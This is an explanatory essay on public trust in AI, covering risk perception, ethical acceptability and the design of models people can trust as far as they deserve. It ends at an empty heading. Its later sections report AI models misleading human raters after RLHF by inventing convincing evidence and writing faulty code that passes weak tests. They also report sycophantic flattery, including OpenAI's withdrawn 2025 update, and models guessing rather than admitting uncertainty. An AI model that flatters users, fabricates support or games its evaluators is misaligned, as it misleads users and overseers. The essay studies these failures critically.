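Programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a field experiment published in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Tasks actually took them 19 percent longer when they could use it. The sample was small and the tools came from early 2025, so the study is poor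 evidence about what AI does for programmers today, but better evidence about their judgement. They could see whether each piece of code worked, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI.

### Does trust rise as AI improves?

Companies and governments often hope that people will come to trust AI as it gets better. AI has certainly got better. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that AI now outperforms human baselines on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions. On a well-known test of fixing real software faults, the best score rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent. Opinion has changed much less in recent years:

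| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, worldwide) | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% | |
| AI products make me nervous (Ipsos, worldwide) | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% | |
| I trust AI not to discriminate (Ipsos, worldwide) | | 56% | 54% | 55% | |

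*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) provides the American figures, and the *AI Index* provides the others. Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and has barely changed since. Only the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks has risen steadily, while nervousness has stayed high. Ipsos changed its list of countries over the years, so small changes in its figures may not reflect changes in opinion.

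Pew Research Center (2026) asks how the increased use of AI "in daily life" makes people feel. The question doesn't mention accuracy, and a person could become more concerned because AI had become good enough to use everywhere. The flat trend is therefore weak evidence about whether people think AI is reliable. The Ipsos question on discrimination is closer to a question about performance, and the answers to it haven't changed much either.

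The averages also combine age groups whose opinions moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30, but fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups lived through the same improvement in AI, so that alone can't explain the difference. Fear for jobs may explain part of it. From 2024 to 2026, the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 12 points among adults under 30, to 73 percent, but by only three points among those aged 50 to 64, to 72 percent.

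Opinion about medical AI has followed a similar course. Yam and colleagues found that 37 percent of Americans expected AI to improve patients' health and 36 percent expected AI to worsen it. These shares were much the same as in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. But among adults under 30, the share expecting worse health rose from 29 to 45 percent, while among those over 65, the share expecting better health rose by eight points to 42 percent.

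This evidence doesn't rule out that reliability affects trust, partly because the people answering the questions change. Suppose that 33 of every 100 adults use chatbots and 60 percent of these users trust them. Two years later another 16 have started using chatbots, perhaps because an employer told them to, and only 30 percent of these newcomers trust them. The share of users who trust chatbots has fallen from 60 to about 50 percent, although nobody has changed their mind.

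People also give better AI harder work. If a chatbot gets one email in ten wrong, its user may ask it only for emails. When a new version writes nearly perfect emails, the user may start asking it for contracts and find mistakes in one in ten. The new version is much more reliable at any given task, but the user sees as many errors as before and has no obvious reason to trust it more.

What people mean by "AI" has probably changed. In February 2026, 29 percent of Americans told Pew that chatbots were the first kind of AI that came to mind, while someone answering in 2021 might have thought of a voice assistant or a robot in a film. Some of the rise in concern since 2021 may reflect people having different technology in mind when they answer.

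A rise in trust would be just as hard to interpret. People might trust AI more because it had improved, because they had got used to it, or because it sounded more confident. To separate these causes, a company could release a better model to a randomly chosen half of its users and ask both halves how often they expect right answers to their own questions. If the half with the better model gave higher estimates, and the estimates were close to the measured rates of right answers, opinion would be following reliability. It would also be worth recording what people do with the answers, since participants' behaviour in Holland and colleagues' experiment changed with the aid's reliability while their trust ratings did not.

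## Can the public be right to refuse a reliable system?

In Yam and colleagues' survey, far more Americans wanted AI to have no part in deciding insurance claims than in translating for patients. Suppose an insurer answered them by proving that its system judges claims as accurately as its best staff. Some people would change their minds and others would not, because people can refuse a reliable system for different reasons:

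- They are mistaken about how reliable it is.
- They have no evidence of its reliability that an outsider can check.
- They object to something else, such as who gains from the system, who suffers from its errors, who has to answer for them, or the loss of a human decision.

Refusing a reliable system is plainly under-trust only when people are mistaken about how reliable it is. People without evidence they can check may trust the system less than it deserves, but they have not reasoned badly. People who object to something other than its reliability may know its error rate exactly.

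Asking people what would change their minds can show which reason they have. Someone who has the figure wrong should be persuaded by the correct one. Someone who doubts the insurer's word will want an independent test. A customer who thinks a person should hear their case will want a right of appeal, and greater accuracy will not persuade them. Many people will have more than one of these reasons.

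### What do people count as risk?

In *Rating the Risks*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked experts and several groups of lay people to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. For 25 of them, the researchers compared these ratings with estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings followed the deaths so closely that the experts seem to have equated risk with annual deaths. Lay people's ratings followed the deaths only moderately. The researchers could predict the ratings of students and members of the League of Women Voters almost perfectly when they also considered how much people dreaded each hazard, how likely they thought an accident was to kill, and how many deaths they expected in a disastrous year.

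All the groups, including the experts, described the hazards in broadly similar ways. They saw the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and those of X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary and familiar. But none of these qualities was related to how risky the experts thought something was. Experts and lay people therefore disagreed less about what nuclear power was like than about whether these qualities should count. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* reports that people in a later study also thought the risks of nuclear power were unfairly distributed, but had few such worries about cars, which kill far more people each year.

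Some of the fear of nuclear power probably did come from overestimating the danger. More than a quarter of respondents expected at least 100,000 deaths from it in a disastrous year. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, and that the odds against one that bad in the following year were about two million to one. The official figure leaves out later deaths from cancer, so the gap is smaller than it looks, and Slovic and colleagues warn that such estimates depend on uncertain inferences. Still, someone who expects 100,000 deaths and also resents having no say has two reasons to refuse nuclear power, and better figures would remove only the first.

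Some influences on people's sense of risk deserve more respect than others. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, counts voluntariness and the distribution of risks and benefits as legitimate ethical concerns, but suggests that it may be irrational to care whether a risk is familiar, nearby or visible. By this standard, a pedestrian can fairly complain that nobody asked them before putting driverless cars on their street, but has a poor complaint if they worry only because the cars' crashes get on the news. Familiarity seems a less clear case to me, because unfamiliar technologies usually lack a long record, so wariness of them can be a crude response to missing evidence.

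### Is distrust a kind of ignorance?

Officials and companies often assume that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, so they usually respond by explaining it further. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. The sociologist Brian Wynne based his case against it on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England.

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the Cumbrian hills. According to Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, scientists first said that it would have no effect. Six weeks later the government banned the sale and movement of sheep, and scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. Years later, when Wynne was writing, about 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions. The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, where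 caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it.

Scientists also ignored the farmers' knowledge when they tested whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. They fenced sheep into small plots for the experiment. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition there and ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. The farmers also lived beside the Sellafield nuclear plant, whose operators had a long record of secrecy, including about a serious fire in 1957.

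The farmers were distrustful because they had watched confident predictions fail, nobody had admitted the mistake, and they had no way to check the next prediction, not because they misunderstood the science. Wynne also attributes their reaction to the threat to their identity as specialists. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* questions whether that adds much, and the failed predictions do seem enough to explain much of the distrust. But they do not justify everything the farmers believed. Many accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to undermine hill farming, and being badly wrong about soil is not evidence of a conspiracy. One case of expert error also cannot show how often the public is right.

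Wynne's later argument, in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008), matters more for people who object to something other than unreliability. He points out that calling a dispute a "risk issue" assumes that risk is all anyone cares about. On that assumption, anyone who disagrees with the experts must have misunderstood or rejected their figures, which is the deficit model again. An insurer makes this mistake if it answers every complaint about its claims system with accuracy figures when its customers are complaining that they have nobody to appeal to.

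Scheer and Sonnberger, in *Addressing “the ones behind”* (2026), argue that people who reject a technology are mainly addressing those responsible for it, since a power station cannot reply. This fits many people's low opinion of AI companies. But knowing whom people are addressing does not tell us what they object to, since someone who complains to a manufacturer about a faulty kettle is still objecting to the kettle.

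### From acceptance to acceptability

Acceptance, like refusal, can be well founded or not. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, distinguishes between the two concepts in the title. Social acceptance means that a community accepts or merely tolerates a technology, while ethical acceptability has to be judged by reflecting on the moral issues the technology raises.

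A community can accept something because it doesn't know what it is accepting. Taebi describes a company that invited communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them that the plant would enrich uranium. The company also consulted people further away rather than those who would live beside the plant.

Acceptance can be a problem even when everyone is well informed. Taebi's main example is a plan for several countries to bury their nuclear waste in one shared repository. This would benefit future generations, because engineers could choose the safest rock from a larger area, and people would have fewer forgotten sites to dig into by accident. But one country would have to take the others' waste. If acceptance were the only test, rich countries could keep paying poor ones to take it, and the poor ones might agree because they had few other ways to get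 the money.

One could object that a poor country is entitled to make that bargain, and that forbidding it would leave the country poorer. Taebi considers compensation legitimate when one place bears a burden for the benefit of many. But it is hard to tell fair compensation from a bribe, and a country's signing the agreement doesn't show that the compensation is fair.

Philosophers cannot settle it alone either. People exposed to a risk have a right to a say, and they know things about their own situation that outsiders do not, as the sheep farmers did. Taebi therefore proposes to combine public opinion with ethical theory through wide reflective equilibrium, a method that comes from the philosopher John Rawls. It works on three levels:

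1. people's considered judgements about particular cases;
2. general principles or rules;
3. moral theories, such as theories of justice.

When the levels conflict, people revise one or another until they fit together. With nuclear waste, they might begin with the principle that each country should bury its own. A theory of what we owe future generations favours burying waste in the safest rock, wherever it is, so the principle has to change, perhaps to allow sharing if the host can refuse. People in a possible host region may then say that their country is too poor to refuse, so the principle has to change again, perhaps to guarantee the host some income whether or not it agrees. Taebi suggests asking people in every country to answer as if the repository were coming to theirs. Their answers might be very cautious, but any agreement would be fair to whoever ended up with the waste.

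Taebi concedes that people may never agree, though trying to could at least show them why they disagree. The method also has no clear rule about what to revise, as *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* admits. A company could therefore always decide to revise the public's judgement rather than the principle, and a populist could always do the opposite.

Van de Poel uses the same method to explain how acceptance relates to acceptability. Taebi reports that van de Poel sees acceptance as an equilibrium in which people take their judgements as given and adjust their principles to fit, while acceptability also requires them to examine those judgements. So acceptance can be evidence of acceptability, though closer examination may overturn that evidence. Acceptance should count for more if people knew what they were accepting and could have refused, and for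 less if they say they accept a system only after it is in place, because people put up with all sorts of outcomes they did not want (Moesker, Pesch and Doorn, 2024, *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*).

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) shows why even very wide agreement needs examining. It discusses the Moral Machine study, which collected about 40 million responses on whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People around the world preferred to save more lives, which most moral theories can support. They also preferred to save people of high social status over those of low status, a preference no carmaker should build into a car. Savulescu and colleagues would give public attitudes most weight where reasonable people disagree about the ethics, and little where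 the attitudes come from prejudice.

If most people reject a system, their refusal is some evidence that something is wrong with the system or with the plan for using it. It no longer counts as evidence if their objection turns out to rest on a false belief or a prejudice.

### What if refusal costs lives?

When the public refuses a system that would prevent deaths, people die who could have been saved, even if the refusal is sincere and thoughtful. Delaying driverless cars may have this effect. Whether these deaths make the refusal wrong depends on the reason for it.

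It does if people have simply got the error rate wrong. They want to be safe, and they are choosing the more dangerous option.

Refusal is harder to judge when people lack evidence about whether a tool works. Suppose ten medical tools look equally good to a hospital, but six would each save ten lives a year and four would each cause 20 deaths. Adopting all ten would save 60 people and kill 80, so the hospital does better to refuse them all, even though six are good. If eight of the ten were good, adopting them all would save 80 and kill 40, so refusing them would lead to more deaths. People without evidence about a particular tool can therefore be wrong to refuse it if they know that most tools like it work. In both cases, testing the tools and adopting only the good ones would save the most lives. The deaths caused by refusing good tools are a better reason to publish test results than to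 ask the public for more trust.

When people object to something other than reliability, the lives at stake still count, but there are usually options besides the system as offered and no system at all. One of the standards that van de Poel lists for an acceptable risk is that no other way of reaching the same end has a higher expected value. If patients would accept a tool once they had a right of appeal, and appeals cost little, then a company that refuses to provide them shares the blame for any delay. The argument from lost lives is strongest when nothing could satisfy the objectors. Someone who opposes any use of AI in sending out ambulances, even if it would save 50 people a year in their city, needs a much better reason than a general dislike of machines.

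### What about people who never agreed?

When users accept a risk for themselves, they often accept it for other people too. In an earlier experiment that Savulescu and colleagues describe, 76 percent of participants said they would prefer driverless cars to take whatever action saved the most lives. But their willingness to buy a car, on a scale up to 100, was 50 for one that protected them and their families and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. A car that endangered several pedestrians to protect one passenger might therefore sell well, but its sales would not show that any pedestrian had accepted the risk.

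The same thing happens with software. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, point out that if one side in a legal dispute uses AI, the other side has to respond to whatever the AI produces. If a lawyer trusts a chatbot too much, the other side may spend hours looking for cases that do not exist. Kieslich and colleagues also note that the EU leaves companies largely responsible for assessing the risks of their own systems and does not require them to consult the people affected.

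Requiring everyone's consent would be too demanding. Taebi cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that it would give each person a veto over any engineering project that affected them. Nobody could drive a car, with or without AI. Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage, a condition van de Poel includes in his list. A pedestrian who never rides in a driverless car could be better off if such cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Showing this would require evidence about pedestrians. Evidence that passengers were satisfied, or that injuries had fallen only among passengers, would not be enough.

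### A hospital tool that fails one group

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with a dangerous infection, 900 from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one. Nurses recognise 80 percent of the infections in each group. An AI tool recognises 95 percent in the larger group but only 60 percent in the smaller one, perhaps because its developers had few examples from that group. The hospital could use the tool for everyone, or use it only for the larger group and have nurses assess the smaller one.

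| Infections missed per year | Nurses only | Tool for everyone | Tool for the larger group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 180 | 45 | 45 |
| Smaller group | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 85 | 65 |

The hospital plans to use the tool for everyone and truthfully announces that it finds 91.5 percent of infections. A patient who refuses it because they think nurses do better is mistaken if they belong to the larger group, but right if they belong to the smaller one. If the hospital treated refusals from both groups as under-trust, it would be wrong about the tool's reliability for the smaller group.

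Neither patient can work this out from the announcement. Since nine in ten of the infected patients come from the larger group, an average of 91.5 percent means that the tool finds at least 90 percent of that group's infections, but it could find anywhere from 15 to 100 percent of the smaller group's. A patient from the smaller group who has heard of other medical tools failing people like them therefore has a good reason to wait for separate results, even if this tool turns out to work well for everybody.

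Now suppose the hospital publishes the results for each group and still wants to use the tool for everyone, because it misses 115 fewer infections than the nurses. Nobody is misinformed any more, but patients in the smaller group can object that the tool would miss twice as many of their infections so that others could be safer. A vote would not resolve their objection, because most of the voters would come from the group that gains. Hansson's standard supports the objection, since the arrangement does not work to these patients' advantage.

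Under Taebi's method, the hospital would look for a principle that fits both the wish to save as many people as possible and the judgement that no group should end up worse off than before. Using the tool only for the larger group satisfies both and misses the fewest infections, so the smaller group's refusal would have improved the plan. An answer would be harder to find if staff could not reliably tell who belonged to which group, or if there were too few nurses to keep checking anyone by hand.

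Some patients may still object to the improved plan. They may want to know whether the hospital or the developer is responsible for a missed infection, or they may want a nurse to examine them however reliable the tool is. The hospital can settle who is responsible before it starts using the tool, and it can let a well-informed adult choose the nurse and accept the higher risk. It has much less reason to abandon the tool entirely because some patients dislike it. That would lead to 135 more missed infections a year in the larger group, many of them in people who would have chosen the tool.

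## How can AI models be designed so that people trust them as far as they deserve?

A hospital can publish how often its tool misses infections in each group of patients. Chatbot users usually have no such figures, so they have to judge an answer by how it reads. A standard way of training chatbots can make their answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

### Training for approval

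After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on people's opinions of its answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People rate the model's answers, or choose the better of two.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings.
3. The developers adjust the language model so that it produces more of the answers that the reward model scores highly.

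None of these steps requires anyone to know which answers are right. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and raters approve of its right answers with probability *a* and its wrong ones with probability *b*. Its approval rate is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 65 percent. Raising the share of right answers to 60 percent would raise approval by five points, and so would persuading raters to approve 50 percent of the wrong answers. Training will therefore tend to favour whichever is easier to achieve. Once raters approve 70 percent of the wrong answers, the same improvement in accuracy adds only two points to approval.

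An AI model's answers can easily win a rater's approval by sounding confident or agreeing with the rater. A rater who can't check a confident guess may approve it, but can see at once that "I don't know" leaves the question unanswered. A rater with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it to one that corrects it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They gave 35 paid raters three minutes to check each of a model's answers to questions about long passages, and gave ten students ten minutes to check each short computer program. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

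| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. After RLHF, the passage model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the few tests that raters wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before RLHF, so carelessness does not explain their extra mistakes.

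These were small models, now several years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The result for programs was also partly due to how the researchers trained the model. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests because they had seen that the students mostly relied on simple tests. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less often. Developers can do the same wherever they can check answers, as in mathematics and much programming, but they can't check advice about a quarrel with a friend in the same way.

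### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's excessive agreement with its users or flattery of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so they do not show how sycophantic the latest models are.

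The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot approved of what a randomly chosen half had done and disapproved of what the others had done. Those who got approval rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's competence 8 percent higher and its moral character 9 percent higher, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again.

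This experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts, so constant disapproval may have been as unjustified as constant approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people's dislike of unfair criticism. The experiment shows that people trust approval more than disapproval, but it didn't test how they would respond to a chatbot that agreed with them only when they were right.

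Making people more suspicious of AI may not protect them from flattery. In another of the experiments, 801 people read replies that the researchers had labelled as written by a person or by an AI. They trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but flattery changed their judgement of the conflict by a similar amount either way.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made ChatGPT flatter users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

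Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its scores on standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it went ahead because of the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

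OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account cannot establish how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. The episode still shows why acceptance is a poor test of trustworthiness. Users preferred the new version, which would have counted in its favour on the acceptance-based conception. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

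### Confidence that users cannot see

A model's calculations are often a better guide to whether its answer is right than the answer's wording. For a multiple-choice question, a model assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Chatbots don't normally show this number.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with people's own estimates. Participants read a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers measured how far the estimates were from the truth by grouping answers that had received similar estimates:

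calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |*c*ₘ − *r*ₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, *c*ₘ is the average confidence in the group and *r*ₘ is the share that were right. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of 50 answers and gets 30 right, and is 60 percent sure of another 50 and gets 25 right. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 20 points.

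Someone who gave each of 100 answers a 55 percent chance of being right would have no calibration error if 55 were right, but would not know which ones to believe. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. With guessing, this would happen 50 percent of the time. The three models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, but the estimates of participants who read the models' usual explanations were higher for it only 59 to 60 percent of the time. These participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

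Longer explanations increased people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible, because people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Another possible cause is that models tend to follow an answer with text that supports it.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence changed accordingly. To simulate a chatbot that always chose the right phrase, the researchers analysed only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people's calibration error was much smaller, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

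However, the participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. Few of them knew the subjects, so when they doubted the model, they had no better answer to give. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. A warning would probably help more if people could look up the answer, ask someone else or decide later.

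The models in these experiments are old, but newer research also finds useful information in models' internal probabilities. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that these probabilities gave right answers a higher score than wrong ones 73 to 86 percent of the time, even in a very small model. Its method uses them to train a model to answer "I'm not sure" to questions on which its confidence was low, without anyone first having to label its answers as right or wrong.

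### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most tests of language models discourage the answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for it. On those tests, a guess can gain a point but not lose one. When they asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

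They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which seems to be a slip.) An answer with a 90 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At 75 percent, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

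This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model has a 95 percent chance of being right on each of 70 questions and a 30 percent chance on each of 30 harder ones. One model answers all 100 questions, and the other abstains on the 30 hard ones.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a target of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 75.5 | 24.5 | 0 | 75.5 | 2 |
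| Abstains when unsure | 66.5 | 3.5 | 30 | 66.5 | 56 |

The model with seven times as many errors ranks higher on the usual score, so a developer who trains models to do well on tests scored this way is likely to produce one that guesses.

The target *t* equals *H*/(*H* + *B*), the threshold above which relying on an output is worthwhile, if a right answer brings a benefit *B* of 1 and a wrong one does harm *H* of *t*/(1 − *t*). The clinic that needed its mole-checking system to be right 99 percent of the time would set a target of 0.99, and the system would lose 99 points for each wrong answer. Someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz might set a target of 0.3.

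Kalai and colleagues say it would be impractical to match every penalty to the harm a mistake would do, because the harm depends on the task and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them. A good model could then adapt to each target, and testers could check whether it does by comparing its error rates at different targets.

By default, a model may set its confidence threshold for answering too low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 27B answered unless its confidence fell below about 39 percent. That policy would be best if a wrong answer did only about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer did good, which seems far too lenient for medical or legal questions. When the researchers gave the model a higher threshold, it abstained more often.

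A scoring rule can make abstaining worthwhile, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule does not ensure that the model can estimate its own chance of being right. With a confidence target of 0.75, a model that is 90 percent confident on questions it gets right only 60 percent of the time will still answer them, and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. Developers therefore have to check that the model's confidence is accurate, and check again for new kinds of question.

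The rule also fits some uses of chatbots better than others. If a long answer contains nine true statements and one false one, leaving out or qualifying the false one is more useful than abstaining from the whole answer. If someone asks whether to leave their job, there may be no right answer to be confident about, an objection Benk and Sokol raise to calibration in general. Even where abstaining works well, people may check the remaining answers less carefully because so few are wrong.

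### Which changes to the interface help?

Developers can also change how people see or use a model's answers without changing the model. A good change should reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance so much that people make worse decisions.

Explaining the AI's output is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, cite a review in which explanations sometimes increased trust, sometimes reduced it and sometimes had no effect. Reduced trust can be a good result, because an explanation may reveal that the system reached its answer for a bad reason. But an explanation can also make people follow wrong advice more often, as seemed to happen in Jakubik and colleagues' loan experiment.

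Peters and Visser argue that designers should encourage healthy distrust alongside trust. They treat distrust as separate from trust, because making people less willing to rely on AI does not help them recognise when it is wrong. That fits Guo and colleagues' finding that people lost most by relying on the AI for the wrong questions, rather than by relying on it too often. An explanation meant to encourage healthy distrust would point out what might be wrong with an answer, whereas Wen and colleagues' models learned to make the strongest case they could for their own answers.

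Designers can also tell people about a system's limitations before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who each judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some saw no examples beforehand, while others saw examples of confident assessments, uncertain ones or both. A final group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment.

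Only this last warning affected how well people's trust in individual assessments matched the AI's performance, and only inconsistently. Compared with having no examples, it made a significant difference on three of the six measures of this match. The researchers recorded ratings of trust, not whether people would have acted on the assessments, so the effect on over-reliance and under-reliance is unknown.

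Participants' trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because they never learned which assessments were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and what people had read explained about 3 percent. Much of this difference may come from how the match is calculated. If everyone reports 70 percent trust, people whose AI was right 70 percent of the time will look perfectly calibrated and people whose AI was right half the time will look over-trusting, even though nobody adjusted their trust to the AI's performance. The set of cases explained only about 6 percent of the variation in trust itself.

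Warnings can also appear during use. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot, making a correction narrowed the gap between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust where someone did so. With six cases and no comparison group, this result only justifies testing the idea properly. The gap could have narrowed because a correction raised the system's estimated trustworthiness, without making the user more careful.

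The more promising remedy is to require people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which this reduced over-reliance, even where the AI also gave explanations. However, it is likely to increase under-reliance, because people tend to defend an answer they have already given.

Whether it is worthwhile to have people answer before they see the AI's answer depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose that people answering yes-or-no questions normally follow 95 percent of an AI's right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. If they have to answer first, they follow 85 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. When the AI is right 60 percent of the time, answering first raises their own accuracy from 65 to 71 percent. When the AI is right 90 percent of the time, answering first lowers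 their accuracy from 87.5 to 81.5 percent, even though they catch more of its errors.

If the extra step makes people reject a further share *g* of wrong answers and a further share *l* of right ones, it improves their accuracy only when the AI is right less often than *g*/(*g* + *l*), which in this example is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. A designer could therefore ask people to answer first only when the model's confidence is below 75 percent, provided that its confidence is accurate. This would also save time, since an extra half-minute on each of 100 questions adds up to 50 minutes. When wrong answers do much more harm than right ones do good, the step would be worth keeping at higher levels of confidence.

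### What developers promise and what pays

OpenAI already had a written policy against flattery when it released the flattering update. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, "explicitly discourages" sycophancy, according to OpenAI. The policy did not prevent the mistake, because no test in the release process measured flattery and the company gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts.

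OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or hallucination, even when trials with users looked good. The second promise matters more because it gives evidence of a model's flaws priority over users' approval.

A company that keeps such a promise may lose users. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it brings people back even though it harms them. Their evidence is indirect, since the 13 percent increase was in what people said they would do after one conversation. A company can still have reasons to act against flattery when it becomes obvious, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update within days. Subtler flattery is less likely to provoke complaints. Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

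For factual questions, a company's incentive to build a model that abstains depends on whether its customers notice errors. A law firm that has paid a penalty for citing invented cases has good reason to pay for such a model. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical date may never discover that the answer was wrong, and may prefer a chatbot that always answers. A company that trains its model to abstain will also fall behind on most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, unless the organisations that run them change the scoring. The researchers therefore want to change the main tests instead of adding another specialised one for hallucinations.

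Companies could also measure how often users accept a chatbot's wrong answers in trials, not just how they rate it. Suppose users give a new version a thumbs-up 70 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the old one. On questions with known answers, they accept 60 percent of its wrong answers, up from 45 percent, but no more of its right ones than before. Judged by ratings alone, the new version is better, even though its users are easier to mislead. A company that had decided in advance to block any release that increased over-reliance would have to keep the old version or fix the new one before releasing it.

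## Should law and institutions aim at more trust or at better-founded trust?

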